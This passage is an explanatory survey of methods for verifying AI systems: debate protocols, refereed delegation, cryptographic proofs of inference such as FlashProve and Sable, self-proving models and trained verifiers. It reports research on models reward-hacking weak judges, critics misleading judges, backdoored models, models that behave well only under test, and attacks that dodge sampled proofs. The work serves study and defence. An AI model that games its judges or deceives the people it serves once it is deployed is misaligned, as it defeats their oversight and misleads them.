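Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out the whole argument. She could never finish the argument about RSA-2048, which would have to cover more than 10<sup>300</sup> possible factors. But an honest Alice can also no longer defend a very long argument by expanding only the parts that Bob disputes.

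### Betting on the subclaims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob a different job. He no longer has to find the false step, only to say how likely each step is to be true:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and then breaks the claim into subclaims.
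3. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. Alice wins or loses points according to how far his earlier probability is from what these new estimates imply, and Bob gets the opposite score.
4. Alice picks a subclaim to break down next, and they repeat the process. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with an argument that works only if all ten of its subclaims are true. Exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 90%. If Alice picks a subclaim and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing.

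Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob, with limited extra computing power, can always find estimates that Alice can't gain on average by disputing. But a dishonest Bob can give the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true. An honest Alice then earns only 0.1 points for proving him wrong about one of them.

The protocol therefore needs *stable* arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument with ten essential subclaims has ρ = 10. Now suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. The claim would be overturned only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies were flawed, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

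An honest Alice must also be able to judge every subclaim in her argument correctly, which the physics debaters often could not. If these conditions hold, she can expect a score of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *d* is the number of levels of subclaims. With five levels, this is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and 1/1,000,000 for ρ = 10, so training would have to pick up a very weak signal. The bound on Bob's work grows with 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

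If Alice has no stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim, which is safer than accepting a false one. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the mistake.

### Does debate favour the truth?

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. Two AI debaters revealed six pixels in total to a judge, a small program trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This was an easy case because the debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not falsify them.

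Language models can say anything. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate. In a separate test, the judge questioned a single AI that argued for one statement, which could be either the true or the false one. Some of the results were:

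| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One AI | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The human judges improved after debates, but they had started below the 50% that guessing would have given, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the general topic. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues note that earlier studies found clearer benefits when the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see. Some of that benefit may come from the quotations themselves.

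Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer one explanation for the mixed results. They had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and a second copy criticise its answers, while a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of merely summarising them. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds made no measurable difference. With only five pairs tested, this explanation is plausible but not established.

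Debaters can also exploit human judges' weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater used arguments designed to trigger a common reasoning error. Of the 188 judges who did not decide by looking for inconsistencies, 119 sided with that debater, compared with two of the eight who did, although eight is too few to prove much. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some evidence that honesty has an advantage, but its questions were matters of opinion, so it doesn't show that true answers win.

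A judge's weaknesses matter more in training, because a model that earns rewards for winning will learn to exploit them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When they trained the model as both solver and critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and then held up much better. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the model was trained with the correct answers.

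This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. They think this is probably the default outcome. A team led by Wells also found that a critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections, even as the solver's accuracy rose.

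The judges in these experiments mostly read a whole debate and decided which side was right. The theorems are about judges who check one narrow step, and few experiments have tested that kind of judging. The evidence so far suggests that debate can help a weak judge, but not that the side arguing for the correct answer reliably wins.

### One honest server

When a program defines a computation exactly, a user can get much stronger guarantees by giving the same job to several servers. This method, called *refereed delegation*, works as long as at least one server is honest. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) built a version, *Verde*, for training and running AI models.

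If two servers return different results, a referee finds the point where they first disagreed:

1. Each server sends hashes of the model's state at several points in the run.
2. The referee finds the first hash that differs. The servers then send hashes from more closely spaced points between that one and the last match.
3. When only one training step is left, the servers send hashes for each operation within it, and the referee finds the first operation where they differ.
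4. The referee carries out that operation itself and rejects any server that got it wrong.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. The honest server has performed every step, so comparing hashes finds the error automatically and obfuscated arguments are not a problem here. But if all the servers are dishonest, the referee will accept a wrong result. Servers run by rival companies are therefore a better choice than several run by one company.

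Two honest servers also have to agree on every bit, but different chips may add numbers in different orders. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) + 1 gives 1, but 10<sup>20</sup> + (−10<sup>20</sup> + 1) gives 0, because rounding removes the 1. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order, which made a small Llama model about 60% slower. The total work, including the second server's, was less than ten times that of a single ordinary run. They estimate that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

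*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) extends the idea to facts that no program can compute efficiently. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two AI models better predicts how proteins interact, and each test requires an expensive experiment. The researcher picks proteins at random and asks two provers for the experimental results and both models' predictions. If the provers disagree about anything, the researcher checks one disputed value, with an experiment if necessary, and uses the data from whichever prover was right. One experiment is enough if one prover is honest. If both provers report the same false result, the researcher sees no disagreement and believes it.

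## Proving which model produced an output

A customer who sends a prompt to an AI company gets back only text. The company or a reseller could have used a cheaper model, rounded the model's weights more coarsely or cut the reply short, and the text might look just as good. A *proof of inference* shows that a particular model produced the reply (inference means running a trained model). A SNARK can provide this proof in principle, because running a model is a computation that can be defined exactly, but the size of the computation makes this difficult.

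The prover here is the company that runs the model, and the model is only part of the computation the company makes a claim about. These proofs therefore protect the customer from a dishonest company or an intruder on its servers, but not from a dishonest model.

### How the proof works

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through dozens of layers, and produces a score for every token that might come next. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves each step of this computation for models with about 32 billion weights.

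The company first commits to the weights by encoding them with an error-correcting code, building a hash tree over the result and publishing the root. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the root and confirm that it belongs to the right model.

Next, the company replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. AI chips normally use floating-point arithmetic, whose results can vary with the order of the additions, but a proof needs a function that gives exactly one result for each input. In Sable, each weight becomes a whole number from −127 to 127, and all the weights in a column share one scale. With a scale of 1/128, for instance, a weight of 0.3 becomes 38, which stands for about 0.297.

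The proof uses finite-field arithmetic, in which numbers that get too large wrap around. Unless the design prevents this, a dishonest prover could pass off a remainder as the real sum. Sable uses a field of about two billion numbers and enforces limits that keep every value too small to wrap.

Most of the work in each layer is multiplying matrices. Suppose the input *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the weights *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the prover claims that the product *C* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and the check goes as follows:

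1. Blend the rows of *A* by taking 1 − 2 = −1 times the first plus 2 times the second, which gives (5, 6).
2. Blend the columns of *B* by taking 1 − 3 = −2 times the first plus 3 times the second, which gives (8, 10).
3. Blend both the rows and the columns of *C* in the same way, which gives the single number 100. This should equal 5 × 8 + 6 × 10, and it does.

If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, *C* would have blended to 106, which is 5 in the field of 101 numbers. In a real model, the sum in step 3 has thousands of terms, and the prover uses sum-check to prove it. This leaves one claim about *B*, which the prover settles by opening the commitment to the weights, and one about *A*. *A* is the result of an earlier step, so the prover has to justify that step next. It works backwards in this way until it reaches the prompt, and the verifier never needs to see the matrices.

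Between the matrix products, the model applies functions that are not sums or products, such as exponentials. The designers compute the rounded results in advance and publish them in a table. A table for 1,024*e*<sup>−*x*</sup>, for example, would pair 0 with 1,024, 1 with 377, 2 with 139 and 3 with 51. The prover must show that every pair it used is in the table.

After the prover has committed to its pairs, the verifier picks a random number β and turns each pair (*x*, *y*) into the single number *x* + β*y*. Suppose the table's entries become 4, 7 and 9, and the prover used the first entry twice and the last one once. For a random *Z*, it has to show that

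1/(*Z* − 4) + 1/(*Z* − 4) + 1/(*Z* − 9) = 2/(*Z* − 4) + 0/(*Z* − 7) + 1/(*Z* − 9).

The left side has one term for each lookup. The right side has one for each table entry, with the number of times the prover used that entry as the numerator. A pair that is not in the table would add a term such as 1/(*Z* − 5) to the left side, and no choice of counts could then make the two sides equal at more than a few values of *Z*. The prover proves both sums with a layered protocol like Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's.

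A prover could cheat this test by repeating a false pair enough times. In a field of 101 numbers, using the same false pair 101 times would add 101/(*Z* − 5), which is 0. Sable's longest proofs contain about 700 billion lookups, far more than the two billion numbers in its field, so Sable tests them in batches too small for this trick to work.

Finally, the proof has to connect the computation to the specific prompt, reply and model. The numbers that enter the first layer must be the committed model's embeddings of the prompt's tokens. Each token of the reply must have the highest score among the possible tokens at its position. The prover can establish this for a whole reply in one pass, because each token's score depends only on the tokens before it.

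Many services choose tokens partly at random, which would let a server generate several replies and choose among them. Sable prevents this by calculating the random choices from the commitment, the prompt and a number that the customer supplies. It also specifies when the reply must stop, because a server could otherwise cut the reply short and every remaining token would still be correct. Once these inputs are fixed, only one reply is acceptable. An intruder therefore cannot leak secrets through the choice of words, though the model itself can still put anything in the reply.

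### FlashProve

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic published *FlashProve*, which does this for a much larger model and keeps the weights secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two examples of what FlashProve could catch: a routing service that secretly switches to a cheaper model, and an attacker who alters the reply on its way to the user. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each token uses only about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters (weights).

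Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these measurements:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100, a common AI chip | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Time to commit to the weights | 39 minutes, which covers about 16 million requests |
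| Size of the commitment | 6.5 MB |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

The last row compares FlashProve with the time that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, takes to read a prompt. Writing a reply usually takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the overhead would be smaller relative to writing.

A company that wants to keep its weights secret can use a commitment for only a limited number of requests. Each proof reveals the encoded weights at a few random positions, and someone who collects enough of these values can reconstruct the rest. Solberg calculates that Sable, which does nothing to hide the weights, would reveal all of them after about 19,000 proofs. FlashProve's commitment lasts much longer, but the company eventually has to replace it.

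FlashProve's context is at most 1,024 tokens, or perhaps 750 words, which is much shorter than many real conversations. By default, each proof covers only the first token after that context. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that checking every token of the reply didn't measurably change the speed. But that option uses a looser standard, which can accept a token that doesn't have the highest score, so the customer has to check how much deviation the settings allow.

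Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists other restrictions. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, and it hides the weights but not the model's architecture. The time it takes to make a proof might also leak something about the weights, and Anthropic did not address this risk in this version.

FlashProve's most important practical restriction is that it covers only an integer version of the model that always picks the highest-scoring token. Companies normally run floating-point versions and choose tokens partly at random. Anthropic's researchers took 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference, and none matched the integer model's first choice at every token, according to Ticong. On two sets of Wikipedia text, the integer model's first choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If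 such differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match at every token less than one time in a thousand, even at the lower rate. A mismatch is therefore very weak evidence that a company has switched models.

A company could avoid the problem by serving the integer version to its customers. Solberg did this with Sable and found that it produced text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version when handling 32 requests at once, and slightly faster than that version when handling one. On two Qwen3 models, the integer versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These losses are modest, but they would affect every customer, including those who never ask for a proof.

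FlashProve has Lean proofs that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. It also has a verifier written in Lean, which is proven to accept only claims that the soundness theorem covers. This verifier is slow, so most users would run a faster C++ version that has no formal proof. Help Net Security reports that the two agreed on every test proof, but FlashProve's designers do not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the fast code all describe exactly the same protocol. The prover, which is the program that generates the proofs, has no formal proof either. A mistake in it could not make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could reveal the model's weights, because zero knowledge depends on the prover following the protocol.

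### How the systems compare

zkLLM, from 2024, was one of the first systems to handle models with billions of parameters. Lagrange (2025), the company that makes DeepProve, says that it proved complete inference for large language models during 2025. VerInf is an earlier system for the same Llama model as FlashProve. Attestable is a start-up that announced its results in August 2026.

| System | Model | What it proves | Reported speed |
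|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One inference, with secret weights | 803 seconds on an A100, an older AI chip |
| DeepProve | Large language models | Every token generated for a prompt | – |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | Inference on 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | By default, one token after a 1,024-token window, with secret weights | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens on one H100 |
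| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | Inference with up to 16,000 tokens of context | 13 to 19 seconds per 1,000 tokens |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Every token of a reply and when it stops, with public weights | About 23 seconds per 1,000 tokens on one RTX PRO 6000 |

Llama 4 Maverick is the largest model in the table, but each token uses only about 17 billion of its parameters, roughly half as many as in Gemma 4 or Qwen2.5. Multiplying the tokens each system handles per second by the parameters each token uses adjusts for this, and gives about 1.8 trillion for FlashProve, 1.6 trillion for Attestable at its lower speed and 1.4 trillion for Sable. These results are fairly close, although the systems use different chips. Sable does not have to hide the weights, but it was measured on 4,096 tokens, and the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones grows with the square of the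 number of tokens.

Some of these figures are harder to rely on than others. VerInf's figure comes from Anthropic, which has a competing system. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable calls its benchmarks alpha results and has not published its software or named its proof system. The improvement since 2024 is better supported, because Solberg released the code behind Sable's measurements and found that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token.

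### Proving only part of the computation

A company can save work by committing to a record of the whole computation, called the *execution trace*, and then proving only a random sample of its steps. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) proposes sampling for this reason. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project despite its name, describes an earlier system, SLP, that took 1,259 seconds to prove 5 of the 163 blocks of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. SLP chose three of the five at random. If half the blocks are wrong, three random blocks will include at least one wrong block about 88% of the time, but if only one block is wrong, they will include it only about 2% of the time.

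The company must not be able to choose the sample. With the Fiat–Shamir transformation, it could keep altering its commitment until the sample missed the bad blocks. This attack takes 12.5 milliseconds against SLP, according to Song, so SLP needs random numbers from an outside source.

Song's own system withstands this attack by drawing 105 samples from each of three pools. A company whose work in one pool is at least half wrong passes with probability at most 2<sup>−105</sup>, and its chance of passing even once in 2<sup>64</sup> attempts is below 2<sup>−40</sup>. But the guarantee doesn't cover a company that gets 49% of the computation wrong in every reply. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% takes 2,073 samples in total instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

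In return, the company can keep its usual floating-point software. The proof checks each sampled step separately and allows for that step's rounding error. A dishonest company could use this allowance to skip some of the work. Song estimates that with 16,000 to 32,000 tokens of context, the company could in theory skip 19–37% of the work by ignoring earlier tokens that barely affect the result, even with an extra check against this.

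Sampling works well against a company that wants to save money, because the cheats that save the most make most or all of the blocks wrong. Using a different model makes every block wrong, and in Song's tests, rounding all the weights to four bits made about 68% of them wrong. Sampling works badly against someone who wants to change only a few words. An intruder could add a security hole to a 1,000-token program by altering ten tokens. A check of 105 random tokens would miss all ten about a third of the time, and the intruder might be able to try again. Song says the system does not protect against small changes like this, though an argument that covers every token would catch them.

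The savings are also still uncertain. For a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, Song's system took about 570 seconds to prove a reply that took 5.5 seconds to generate, a higher ratio than FlashProve's. Song therefore suggests proving only about 1% of replies, chosen at random after the company has committed to all of them. A company that cheats on one reply would escape detection 99% of the time, but one that cheats on 1,000 would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of escaping detection.

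A verifier that has the weights can use methods that need less computation. *TOPLOC* stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal numbers for every 32 tokens. The verifier runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares the result with the fingerprint, allowing for small differences in rounding. In the published tests, this detected every change of model, prompt or precision. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows how to reproduce a chip's rounding exactly by simulating it in software. An auditor with access to the weights could use either method, but a customer of a company that keeps them secret could not.

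### Evaluators and regulators

Outside evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities before and after release, but they usually cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the company later sells. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants considered this problem both commercially important and solvable with current methods. With proofs of inference, it would work like this:

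1. The company gives the evaluator a commitment to the model, and proves that each reply in the tests came from that model.
2. The evaluator publishes the commitment along with the test results.
3. Users ask the company for proofs about their own replies and check them against the published commitment.

Users should get the commitment from the evaluator or another party they trust, because one that comes only from the company might belong to a different model. They also need to know about any instructions that the company adds to their prompts, because the same weights can behave very differently with different instructions. In Sable, the customer has to receive the full text that the model read, and the verifier rejects a proof about a longer text whose beginning the customer can't see.

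Governments could use the same method to enforce rules about which models a company may run. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes rules that the United States, China and other countries might agree on. Under these rules, developers would have to commit to every saved version of a model during training, and an AI system would need approval before anyone used it, even inside the company. A proof of inference could show that a reply came from an approved model without revealing the model to a rival government.

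It is much harder to prove how much computing a company has done. Song describes a result called *Hollow-LLM*, which shows that a model with a large architecture can need little computation if most of its weights are zero or follow a simple pattern. Suppose a company has promised to use a data centre only for serving customers, and it proves that the centre produced a billion tokens with a model of 400 billion parameters. An inspector might calculate that this would have kept all the chips busy. But if 90% of the weights were zero, the company could skip about 90% of the multiplications and use the spare chips to train another model in secret, and every proof would still be valid. The inspector therefore also needs evidence that the committed model requires that much computation, for example from examining its weights before the model is approved.

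Companies could also try to prove how they trained a model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that a customer who pays for extra training on their own data cannot tell whether the company skipped some of it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that its system can certify the result of training a much larger model in less time than earlier systems took to certify a single training step on a small one. However, the tests used synthetic numbers with the dimensions of real models, so they measured speed but did not certify an actual training run.

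The extra computation is still a serious obstacle for the largest models. Proving inference with FlashProve takes 72 times as much GPU time as the inference itself. If the ratio were the same for training, proving a $100 million run would require about $7 billion of additional computing.

Even a perfect proof of training would cover only the runs that the company chose to report. It could show that one run used 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but not that the company did no other training. To enforce a limit on total training compute, inspectors would need to know where all the relevant chips are and how they were used, and cryptography alone cannot reveal chips that a company has hidden.

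### Provenance and truth

Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) mentions that a software developer could use FlashProve to show that an advanced security model reviewed some code. Suppose the developer sends a program to model *M*, which replies, "I found no vulnerabilities". A bank that wants to buy the program checks the proof and learns that *M* gave this reply to this prompt.

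The program may still have a serious flaw that *M* either missed or found and left out of its reply. The proof is valid in either case, because it shows only that these weights produce this reply to this prompt. If someone planted a backdoor in *M* during training, the backdoor is part of the committed weights, so a reply it causes is a genuine output of *M*.

The developer also chooses which replies to prove. Suppose *M* misses the flaw one time in 20, and each new wording of the request gives it a fresh chance to miss it. A developer who tries 14 wordings has about an even chance of getting at least one clean review, and can show the bank that review while hiding the others. The bank can prevent this by writing the prompt itself and requiring a proof of the first reply.

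The proof's value to the bank therefore depends on what the bank already knows about *M*. If independent tests have shown that *M* misses 5% of such flaws, the bank can apply that figure to its own review, because the proof shows that *M* did the review and not a cheaper substitute. The proof is also evidence that the reply came from *M*, which *M*'s provider cannot easily deny if the reply turns out to be false. But a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass the evaluation and then deliberately mislead the bank, with a valid proof for every reply. To check that the program is safe without trusting *M*, the bank needs a proof about the program itself.

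## Models trained to prove their answers

For some questions, developers can train a model to prove that its answer is right. The model gives its answer and then, as the prover, tries to convince a verifier, which is an ordinary program written by people. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues call such a model a *self-proving model* in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024).

Without a proof, users have to rely on the model's test score, which can be misleading. For example, *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) reports that small networks trained to find the largest number that divides two given whole numbers can score 95% on random pairs while getting only a handful of the possible answers right. This happens because small answers are so common (about 61% of random pairs have the answer 1). The score is therefore very little evidence that a network is right about a pair whose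 answer is 53.

The definition of a self-proving model depends on a sound verifier *V* for a type of question with one correct answer per input, and a probability distribution μ over the inputs. A model is *β-self-proving* if, with probability at least β, it answers a random input from μ and convinces *V* to accept the answer.

The soundness of *V* does not depend on the model, so it holds for every input, as in any interactive proof. Classical completeness also holds for every input, but a trained network makes mistakes, so β only describes its average success over μ. If users ask questions unlike those in μ, the model may fail to prove its answers more often, but *V* will be no easier to fool.

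### Proving a greatest common divisor

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The certificate is a pair of whole numbers called *Bézout coefficients*. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53 and the coefficients are 1 and −1, because 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 53 divides both numbers. Together, these checks ensure that the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. An answer of 1 would pass the division test, but the model could not supply coefficients for it, since every such combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

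They trained a network with only 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000, using two methods:

- In *transcript learning*, the trainer uses an honest prover to produce many examples of questions with correct answers and accepted proofs, and the model learns to imitate them. The honest prover here was Euclid's algorithm, an ancient procedure for finding the greatest common divisor.
- In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback* (RLVF), the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training makes the ones that the verifier accepts more likely. This needs no honest prover, but the model must already succeed some of the time, so they began with a model trained on transcripts.

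They also tried adding the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the transcripts. The model then writes out steps like these before its certificate, and the verifier ignores them. The results on new pairs of numbers were:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
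| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

A model can evidently be much better at answering questions than at proving its answers. After plain transcript learning, the verifier rejected 39.7% of the answers, although about 97% of the rejected answers were correct. Adding intermediate steps helped most and took about 75 minutes of training on one graphics processor, while the RLVF run took more than a month.

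The experiment has little practical value, because a user could run Euclid's algorithm instead. Self-proving models would be more useful for problems that are hard to solve, but then the trainer may not have an honest prover for the model to learn from. One way around this is to start from the solutions. In an example from Amit and colleagues, the model is given a large prime *p* and has to factor *p* − 1. Factoring is hard, but the trainer can pick the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and keep the result if it is prime, as with 2 × 3 × 7 + 1 = 43. But problems made this way may differ from the ones users have, so the model may learn patterns specific to the generated problems instead of a general method.

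Short proofs are also easier to learn. Amit and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the number of transcripts sufficient for training grows with the square of the number of tokens the prover sends. One of these, a form of convexity, does not generally hold for neural networks, so the theorem is only a rough guide.

### Rewards from unsound verifiers

Versions of RLVF soon became widespread. In November 2024, Nathan Lambert and colleagues used one, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, to train the language model Tülu 3, and in 2025 other researchers applied the method to medicine and robotics. But the verifiers in this work have rarely been provably sound, as Paradise (2026) points out in *Self-Proving Models*.

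A program can reward a model for mathematics by comparing the model's final answer with an answer key. This is useful in training, but it cannot check answers to unsolved problems. If a program rewards a model for code that passes a few tests, the model may learn to write code that passes those tests but fails on other inputs. Paradise lists such "verifier hacking" as a possible result of using verifiers that are sound only on average.

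### Verifiers that are also trained

Nobody can write a sound verifier for many useful tasks, such as checking whether a program does what a customer asked for in plain English. Researchers have therefore tried training the verifier too. In a *prover–verifier game*, which Cem Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, training rewards one network for judging claims correctly and another for getting its claims accepted. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, generalised these games and compared several protocols:

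| Protocol | Provers | What happens | What ideal players could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil's game | 1 | The prover sends one message | NP |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | 2 | One prover tries to help and the other to mislead, with one message each | MA, which is like NP but lets the verifier toss coins |
| Debate | 2 | Two opposed provers argue over several rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | The verifier questions the prover over several rounds | PSPACE |
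| Neural interactive proof with two provers | 2 | The verifier questions two provers that cannot communicate | NEXP |

In the first experiment, small networks were trained to tell whether two graphs of about ten points were isomorphic. A verifier too weak to solve the problem alone became almost perfect when it could question one prover. A simple strategy that works is to pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for a matching point in the other. Anil's game, in which the verifier cannot ask questions, did not help. Neither did the protocols with two provers, probably because this strategy is harder to learn with two.

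The second task was to judge whether Python programs met a written description. Each coding problem came with a correct program and one with a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o mini as the verifier, and both were trained for eight rounds. Every protocol gave better accuracy than training the verifier alone. The two kinds of neural interactive proof did best, with gains of around 11%.

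Part of this gain may have come from a flaw in the training method. Each round kept only the examples that the verifier had judged correctly, which made the lone verifier reject too many programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day corrected the flaw, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the other protocols changed little and in some cases fell.

They also ran the trained verifier ten times on each program and counted the programs it misjudged every time. Before the correction, the protocol with two isolated provers did best on this measure. The correction reduced these errors in every protocol, and debate did particularly well.

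These errors matter because they persist when the check is repeated, unlike errors in a sound interactive proof. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees for conversations between people and language models assumed independent rounds and an idealised verifier.

### Why testing does not prove soundness

Hammond and Adam-Day proved that if the verifier chooses its strategy first and the prover then finds the best response, the equilibria of their games are exactly the valid proof systems, up to a small error. This can fail if both choose at once, because the prover might send gibberish while the verifier ignores it, and neither can do better by changing its strategy alone.

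But the theorem is about the verifier's worst error on any input, while training usually reduces its average error on a finite set of examples, against whichever prover it faces. A low average error implies a low worst-case error only under conditions that do not always hold. Unlike sum-check, a language model with billions of weights has no known mathematical proof of soundness.

Testing can still provide evidence that a verifier rarely accepts wrong answers. If it rejects all of 3,000 randomly chosen wrong answers, we can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 0.1% of wrong answers of the same kind from the same prover. But if the true rate is 0.1%, a hostile prover with its own copy of the verifier could privately try 5,000 varied wrong answers and have more than a 99% chance of finding one that the verifier accepts. A more capable prover might also find kinds of errors that the testers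 never thought of.

Training a verifier against deceptive provers can help. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained provers to play both a helpful role and a "sneaky" one, in which they tried to get wrong answers accepted. Hammond and Adam-Day report that the verifier became harder to fool during training. They also warn that such training teaches a powerful model to mislead, and that their own methods do not guarantee safety. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses a language model as the verifier without training it further. It tests whether the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones, but does not claim formal soundness.

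### Checking a whole model

Someone buying a model may want evidence of its overall accuracy instead of a proof of each answer. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, imagines a seller who asks $1 million for a model that gets 80% of the buyer's test cases right. The buyer can measure the 80% with a modest number of examples, but it is harder to know whether it is good. If a similar model could reach 95%, the buyer should look elsewhere.

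Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, call this problem *PAC verification*, after "probably approximately correct", a standard definition of learning. Let *H* be a class of rules, *L*(*h*) the fraction of cases that a rule *h* gets wrong, and *L*(*H*) the lowest error that rules in *H* can achieve. The class is PAC verifiable if there are a prover and a verifier that meet two conditions for every distribution of labelled examples and every positive ε and δ:

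- **Completeness:** with the honest prover, the verifier outputs a rule *h* with *L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(*H*) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Soundness:** with any prover at all, the verifier either rejects or outputs such a rule, with probability at least 1 − δ.

This is worth doing only if the verifier needs fewer examples, or examples that are easier to obtain, than it would need to learn a good rule itself. The guarantee also covers only average accuracy on one distribution. Kolli and Anand note that clients may also want to check that a model is fair, or that it still works when the data change.

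If the buyer knows that some rule in *H* is almost perfect, it only needs to measure the error rate of the seller's rule. Otherwise, the seller has to show that no rule in *H* is much more accurate. Suppose each rule diagnoses a disease whenever a test reading reaches some cutoff, and the seller's rule is wrong for 16% of patients. The seller points out that 15% of all patients are ill with readings below 40, and another 15% are healthy with readings of at least 60. A cutoff of 40 or more misses everyone in the first group, and a lower cutoff misdiagnoses everyone in the second. Every rule is therefore wrong for at least 15% of patients, so the seller's rule is within one percentage point of the best. The buyer can check these percentages on a random sample.

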